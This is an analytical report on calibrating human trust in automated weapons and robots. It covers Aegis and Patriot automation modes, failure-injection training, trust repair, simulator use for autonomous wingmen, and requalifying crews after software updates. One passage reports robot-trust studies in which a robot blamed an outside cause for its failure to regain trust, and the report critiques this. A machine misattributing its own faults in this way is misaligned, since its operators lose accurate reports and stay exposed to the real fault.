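An Aegis crew can automate one small part of the work, such as IFF queries in one area, and do the rest by hand. Patriot's automatic engagement mode gave crews much less choice, and Hawley calls this the system's major problem.

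Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training can build in a bias towards the machine or towards people, but that neither approach prevents every disaster, since the Vincennes carried Aegis. The comparison is good evidence that doctrine is a choice, because two services made different choices with similar machines. It can't reliably show which choice is safer, because the services also differ in their crews, their surroundings and the threats they face, and nobody has set out how many correct engagements each made for every wrong one.

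Another problem is that the Navy training manual Kahn and colleagues quote is from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it can't show what that crew had learned. Its warnings may even be a response to the accident.

Distrust of equipment doesn't always make a crew more cautious. The manual warns that IFF may be malfunctioning, but it also tells crews short of time to assume a contact is an enemy if they can't get the correct reply. A crew following that rule could shoot down a friendly aircraft because of a fault it had been warned about.

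In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign crews using one system to start in automatic or semi-automatic mode, then show them all the same simulated raids.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Letting crews see a machine fail in training can teach them that it is fallible. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but this was not enough to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Someone can look at the right evidence and still fail to see that it contradicts the machine's advice, so crews also need practice at interpreting what they check.

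Everyday use is a poor substitute for such training because a few trouble-free runs teach people very little about rare failures. Kahn and colleagues cite research on driver-assistance systems in which people who learned only by driving could misunderstand or misuse the system after a few encounters.

Instructors have to inject failures far more often than they occur in service, or crews would hardly see any. This can teach crews to override the machine too often. Suppose a classifier mislabels one track in five in training but only one in 50 in service. If a crew learns to override a fifth of the labels and keeps doing so in service, at least nine in ten of its overrides will be wrong. A unit could use sessions with many failures to teach crews what mistakes look like, then longer sessions at the real rate to practise waiting for them.

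Crews can also practise judging reliability. In the mine-detection experiment reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people first searched sonar images without automation and learned whether each answer was right. The experimenters then showed them one example each of the aid finding a mine, missing one, correctly reporting none and raising a false alarm. This is a good start for crews too, because people who know their own accuracy can compare it with the machine's. The crew could then predict how many of the machine's next 50 labels will be right in each condition and see the true count immediately afterwards.

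Instructors should also vary the timing of failures. Scielzo and Lin found signs that early accuracy anchors trust, so a course that always opens with a flawless demonstration may leave crews too trusting.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

After a real failure, a crew may stop using a machine that is still useful. Researchers have tried, mostly in civilian settings, to repair trust by having robots apologise, explain, deny fault or promise to improve.

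*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective ways to repair trust, and that specific explanations work better than general ones. Promises are riskier, because when a robot promised to do better and then failed again, trust dropped further than if it had said nothing. Webb and Hunt are more cautious and report that no method has proved superior, although apologies work best soon after the failure and explanations work less well when the failure is severe.

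Researchers also disagree about where a robot should place the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that robots did better when they apologised and took responsibility than when they denied it, and that denial was sometimes worse than no response. But *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed something outside the robot.

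A military crew should be told the true cause of a machine's failure. If jamming caused it, the crew can trust the machine again once the jamming stops. If the software was at fault, blaming jamming might restore trust just as well, but the crew would still be exposed to the same fault.

Attempts to repair trust also become less effective after repeated failures. Kalluri cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four repair methods fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three failures. Webb, Huang and colleagues point out that the robot kept failing, so trust may not have had time to recover.

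The participants may also have been right. In the earlier example, a machine is either good, failing once in 100 uses, or bad, failing once in five. A crew that is 95% sure it has the good one and then sees three failures in ten uses should be only about 1% sure afterwards, with or without an apology.

### Keeping trust good enough

In July 2026 Webb and Hunt argued that teams should "satisfice" trust, which means keeping it good enough for the task at hand, instead of treating it mainly as something to repair after a failure. A team can do this by raising trust, or by giving a person more control so that the task requires less trust. It can also lower trust by warning people when a task may be too hard for the robot.

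Trust can be too low for a task even if the robot has made no mistake. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, but a person should more closely control an unreliable drone flying near civilians. Webb and Hunt want teams to write down such conditions before the mission, including what would trigger a change and who is responsible for what.

They draw on their group's experiment, in which 22 people each searched a large room with two robots. The researchers deliberately interrupted communications, and one participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Telling people beforehand what a robot will do when communications fail might prevent some of that loss of trust.

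Written conditions are the most useful part of the proposal. Webb and Hunt would also have software estimate trust during the mission, from signs such as how closely people and robots move together, and use the estimate to prompt a change. This idea is much less well founded, because such signs are hard to interpret and an operator may be wrong to distrust a robot. If a robot gave up control whenever its operator distrusted it, a good robot would do very little under a nervous operator, and an overconfident operator would let a bad one continue. A unit should base the level of autonomy mainly on what the machine can do in the mission's conditions and how serious a mistake would be.

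### Simulation before exercises

Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who rode in the X-62A, argued in July 2026 that pilots should first train with wingmen in simulators. He said crews have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" and can complete more trials in simulators with a person in the cockpit than in the air (Defense News, 2026). He also worried that the Air Force would use early setbacks in Red Flag, its large air-combat exercise, as an excuse to retreat.

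Pilots need many trials to have a good chance of seeing a rare failure. If an autonomous wingman mishandles one order in 100, a pilot who gives 30 orders in live flights has a 26% chance of seeing a failure. After 300 orders in a simulator, the chance is 95%, provided the simulator reproduces the fault.

That condition is hard to meet. Kendall said that in simulations, crews with wingmen were easily beating crews without them and losing no crewed fighters. Those results depend on how well the simulation represents the enemy, and Kendall said that understanding China's systems and tactics is a "hard game". Live exercises are needed to check the simulation as well as the crews.

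A unit could guard against both giving up on the aircraft too soon and becoming complacent by writing down the simulator's forecast before an exercise. Suppose the simulator predicts that the autonomous wingmen will mishandle two of 40 orders. Even if that forecast is right, three or more failures would happen by chance about one time in three, so three failures would be no reason to withdraw the aircraft. Nine would almost certainly mean the simulator had missed something.

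Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* reports that Kendall also suggested using simulation to judge whether operators' interventions are necessary. An instructor could rerun a scenario from the moment a pilot stepped in, leave the software in charge and see what happens. This would identify good and bad overrides much faster than waiting for accidents.

### When the software changes

Kendall recalled that after each flight of the AI-controlled F-16, testers ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight. The pilot could therefore start the next morning with no experience of the new version. Frequent changes are also easy on the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, because developers can replace the tactics software without touching the flight controls.

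An update can mislead a crew even when it makes the machine more accurate. Suppose the old version of a classifier labels 180 of 200 test tracks correctly. The new version corrects 14 of the 20 mistakes but makes 8 new ones, so it gets 186 right. The crew has learned to expect only 6 of the new version's 14 mistakes. They may also keep overriding the 14 labels that the update corrected.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add alerts and controls to its automated steering, and delivered the changes over the air. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers got no training, only a written summary they could ignore, and suggest that organisations may need to make users requalify.

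In 2021 the U.S. Naval Institute published a proposal to certify an autonomous aircraft's software, hardware and mission together, just as the Navy requires an F/A-18 pilot to train further before flying a P-8 patrol aircraft. Specialists would approve each new version before squadrons used it. According to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, the Air Force unit that experiments with robot wingmen already treats their tactical software like a student pilot. The software must reliably hold position and avoid traffic before it moves on to tactics.

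None of these sources tests how much retraining a crew needs after an update. The following procedure is therefore an inference from the evidence on trust and reliance:

1. Show the version number on the crew's display, and record it with every decision.
2. Keep a fixed set of recorded cases and run them through the old and new versions. List every case where the answer changed.
3. Replay those cases for the crew. Ask them to predict the new answer, then show it to them along with the truth.
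4. Keep the machine in an advisory role, for the tasks that changed, until the crew passes a test on unfamiliar cases.
5. Compare overrides and accepted mistakes before and after the update. If the crew keeps overriding labels that are now correct, repeat the third step.

The fixed cases can also reveal an unannounced change. If software that should always give the same answer to the same input gives a different one, the unit should find out why before the mission. But this check can't detect a change in the enemy's behaviour, which is a good reason to keep adding recent cases.

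### A plan for one air-defence crew

The example below applies these ideas to a crew whose classifier labels radar tracks. The numbers are invented.

The unit collects 400 recorded or simulated tracks that are hard to identify. They include friendly aircraft with broken IFF, false tracks caused by two radars interfering, decoys, and real missiles that look like aircraft. About half are real missiles, so a crew can't pass by always holding fire. Instructors use 200 tracks for training and keep the other 200 for a test.

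In training sessions with injected failures, the classifier mislabels a fifth of the tracks. The mistakes come early in some sessions and after hours of quiet in others. Crews know that the rate is artificially high, and they later spend two weeks at the real rate of 2%.

**Conditions for each mode.** The commander writes these down before the mission.

| Situation | What the machine may do | When this ends |
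|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft nearby, IFF and data link working | Recommend a shot; an operator approves it | The situation changes |
| IFF or data link broken | Recommend a shot; the operator also needs a source other than the radar | A technician confirms the repair |
| Ballistic missile raid, no friendly aircraft in the area | Fire automatically at ballistic missiles only | The raid ends, a friendly aircraft approaches or ten minutes pass |
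| New software, crew not yet requalified | Label tracks for comparison, but not recommend shots | The crew passes its test |

The second row needs an exception for when a missile seems to be heading for the battery and nobody else can confirm it. The commander should decide beforehand which mistake to risk, because the crew won't have time to debate it.

For each label, the crew's system logs the software version, the mode, the crew's decision and the evidence they used. Instructors then add what the track really was and judge the entry against it. In combat, instructors may never find this out, and should then mark the entry "unknown" rather than assume the crew was right. The log should be separate from disciplinary records, or crews may avoid overrides they would have to defend.

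| | First training sessions | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that the crew overrode | 8 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Right labels that the crew overrode | 16 of 160 | 12 of 160 |
| Tracks right after the crew's review | 152 of 200 | 174 of 200 |

The classifier alone gets 160 tracks right in each set, so the crew went from making the results worse to improving them. But this doesn't show that the crew is ready, because if it overrode labels at the same rates in service, it would catch 13 of the 20 mistakes in every 1,000 labels and reject about 74 correct ones.

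Nearly six wrong overrides for each mistake caught may be acceptable if the crew is holding fire on possible friendly aircraft, but not if it is letting missiles through. The instructors should look at these two kinds of override separately during the two weeks at the real rate. If most of the harmful overrides come from operators who only rechecked the same radar display, the unit can require a second source before anyone overrides a "missile" label in a raid.
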